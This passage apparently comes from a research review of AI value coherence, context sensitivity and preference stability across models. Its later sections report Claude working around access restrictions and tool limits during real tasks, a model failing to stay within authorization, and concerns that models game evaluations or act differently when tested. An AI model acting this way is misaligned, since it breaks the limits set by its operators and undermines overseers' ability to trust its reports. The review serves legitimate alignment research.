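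The utilities of different models also became more alike with scale, as a believer in natural abstractions might expect. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared training data is the cause, a problem that also affects comparisons of models' concepts. The models' values were not always the ones their developers intended. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones.

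A ranking of preferences can still predict the choices of newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits a separate ranking for each of seven models in four domains, including religion and public policy. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, the figure was 93.6%, close to that of much larger models. As its title indicates, the paper examines whether preferences measured this way motivate behaviour.

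### The same question inside a different task

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes from a similar set of 50, but varied the task the model was doing when it chose. In one condition, the model answered a bare question, as in the earlier study. In the others, it was writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, and it could reason briefly before choosing.

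The broad order of outcomes barely changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings. Saving lives came above receiving money, which came above owing it. But on average, 60.8% of outcomes had ranks that differed significantly between at least two tasks. The researchers also calculated how much of one outcome each model would trade for another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five exchange rates was 2.47 times the lowest.

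Some of the changes affected choices that matter for safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when writing a video script and in none during the other tasks.

Simple rewording had much less effect. In a related experiment, Llama-3.3-70B compared countries on traits such as life expectancy and how cool their people are. Paraphrasing the prompt made a significant difference in 10% of tests, and changing the task did in 37%. This explains how Mazeika and colleagues could find their results robust to changes in wording while Trhlik and colleagues found large shifts.

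These results fit shard theory well, since it predicts values that vary with context. But the model could also be writing differently for different users without any change in its own values, as a speechwriter does for different clients. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in preferences from a change in the model's prediction of what the user expects. Separating them is especially hard for the video script, because the model has to write in the user's voice. Someone who thinks a capable model has one underlying set of values could therefore attribute the differences to skilled writing.

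The comparison between models is ambiguous in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama-3.1-8B the least, whereas one would expect the opposite if values simply became more unified with capability. But a more capable model may also be better at writing like a Reddit user, and five models are too few to establish a trend.

Other formats also produce inconsistent answers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether models' numerical judgements of offers with listed prices fit one stable utility measured in dollars, and finds that they don't. But the models were judging on behalf of people whose preferences the researchers had described, so the inconsistency may be weak evidence about any values of the models' own.

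### Does more of a good thing stay better?

A utility function can fit a fixed list of choices without predicting new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore made weaker and stronger versions of outcomes from Mazeika's list, turning each outcome into a seven-rung "ladder". If a model prefers a small gain in press freedom to a new bicycle, it should also prefer a large gain. They had models compare every rung of 100 ladders with 30 fixed alternatives, asking each question 20 times.

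Each combination of a ladder and an alternative gives a curve showing how often the model chose each rung over that alternative. A coherent model's curve should never dip as the rungs get better. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of curves passed this test. The models could rank the rungs, since they chose the better one 97.3% of the time when comparing two directly.

A pass rate of 59.5% is better than it sounds, because a curve has six steps and a single dip fails it. If each step independently went the right way 92% of the time, about 60% of curves would pass. Ajayi and colleagues also found that most curves had a clear upward trend, so the models were far from choosing at random.

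Size didn't reliably help, but letting a model reason before it answered did, as the three GPT-5.4 models show:

| Model | Curves without a dip, reasoning off | Curves without a dip, reasoning on | Curves with a clear trend, reasoning off | Curves with a clear trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
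| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

The last two columns are a reason for caution about the pass rates. A model that chooses the alternative over every rung produces a flat curve, which passes because it never dips. Fewer curves had a clear trend with reasoning on, so some of the apparent gain in coherence may come from models making the same choice at every rung. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but the smallest share of curves with a clear trend.

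Reasoning helped much more with some values than with others. It raised GPT-5.4's pass rate from 56% to 90% on outcomes about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. If reasoning before an answer is a small-scale version of reflection, the results partly support both sides. Those who expect reflection to unify an agent's values, as in value systematization, predicted the improvement. Shard theorists can point out that reasoning left the most contested values almost as inconsistent as before.

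### Conflicts outside questionnaires

The choices in these studies have no consequences for the model, but a model acting as an agent may have to choose between finishing its task and respecting a limit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

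A shard theorist would say that the context activated the model's drive to finish the task more strongly than any value it placed on staying within limits. Soares could see an early form of what he predicts, in which a capable system treats a safeguard as an obstacle. Both explanations fit, as does the simpler one that the model didn't recognize some of the limits as limits. Anthropic withheld details to protect the organisations involved, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell which explanation is right.

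A controlled experiment would train two values into a model separately, measure the strength of each, and then put them in conflict in situations training never covered. None of the language-model studies above does this. The maze experiment comes closer, but its second goal arose by accident.

### How far preferences survive further training

Mazeika and colleagues also had each model rank futures in which its preference between two outcomes had reversed, alongside the other outcomes in the study. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strong preferences. Shard theorists and MIRI's researchers would both predict this.

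A model can rank a change to its preferences low without resisting it, and Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that current models resist. They changed one model's preferences fairly easily by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer as a citizens' assembly would, using language models to simulate the citizens. The model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, which removed about two-thirds of the disagreement.

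The experiment shows that a preference can fit a utility function well and still be easy to overwrite, but it doesn't refute the claim that agents will protect their values. Training changes a network's weights whatever the network prefers, so the network can defend its values from inside only by behaving in a way that gives the algorithm nothing to correct, as Turner's robot might by avoiding the sapphire. A small model that answers questions one at a time has little chance of doing so. Work on emergent misalignment also shows that a few thousand examples can displace a model's usual good behaviour.

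In both cases, the training directly rewarded different behaviour. The main worry about transfer is that training aimed at something else, such as better science or longer plans, might change a value as a side effect. To test that, researchers would have to measure a model's preferences, train it on unrelated skills, and measure them again in several contexts. The citizens' assembly experiment did not check whether the new preferences would survive such training.

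### What developers report across successive models

AI companies publish safety assessments with their models, but these may not show whether good values last as capability grows. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low" for Claude Opus 5. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) raised the rating to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), published three weeks later, kept it at "low", as did the card for the newer Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with that rating but complained that such assessments "continue to ultimately be a function of vibes".

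Anthropic said it changed the rating from "very low" to "low" because it was less certain after models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, not because it had measured worse values in the newer model. According to the contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the argument behind the rating covers not only values but also whether models could act covertly, how much harm their known faults would do, and whether monitoring and other safeguards would limit the damage. A model with worse values could therefore get the same rating if it had better safeguards.

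The more detailed results for Opus 5.5 are mixed. Compared with Opus 5, it did better in long conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. When it worked as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic normally applies, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. One would expect changes to differ by topic if training shaped many separate dispositions. But these differences could also come from a different mix of training data, or from a single value of avoiding harm that the model applied unevenly.

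These comparisons would be weak evidence even if the ratings measured values directly, because Opus 5.5 isn't Opus 5 after a period of learning and reflection. Developers train each model towards the values they want and correct faults they found in earlier ones, so good behaviour in a successor may show only that they repeated the training successfully. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Anthropic lists this among the limits of its risk assessment, along with sudden changes as models grow and misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

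Outside checks have helped only a little. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only what Anthropic had written, and Anthropic could veto publication, though they state that the company redacted nothing and that their conclusions didn't change during its review. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that they questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk is low. In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that models might influence how they are evaluated and so be rated too favorably, as IBTimes UK reported in *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

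OpenAI's test results are less reassuring but just as hard to interpret. In September 2026, the company shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which, according to press reports, the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its authorization. Soares would expect such failures to become more common as models improve, but they could also mean that one round of training went less well. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would need to give the same tests to several generations of models and know how the training of each one differed.

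### No test yet across an ontology shift

None of these experiments has tested whether a value survives a real ontology shift, in which the model's concepts themselves change. Moving the cheese changed the maze but not the network's concepts, and giving a language model a different writing task also leaves its concepts unchanged. The training with the citizens' assembly deliberately changed a model's preferences but did not teach it a new picture of the world. Successive models probably have different concepts, but developers train values into each one again.

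A small version of the missing experiment seems feasible. Researchers could reward an agent in a simulated world for gathering one kind of stone, then stop all rewards and train only its ability to predict what happens next. The new data would show that stones are made of parts, that some stones that look different have the same parts, and that some that look the same have different parts. The researchers would then observe which stones the agent gathers. A control agent would get the same amount of further training without the new physics, to show how much of any change was ordinary forgetting.

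If the natural abstraction reply is right, an agent whose goal is tied to a natural concept should keep gathering the stones that fit that concept, across different network designs. Shard theorists would expect the goal to last longer in an agent that learned to want the stones in many situations than in one that learned from a single cue. Both replies would be weakened if the goal didn't last in such a simple world. If it did last, the result still wouldn't address Soares's main worry unless the agent could also reflect on why it was gathering stones.
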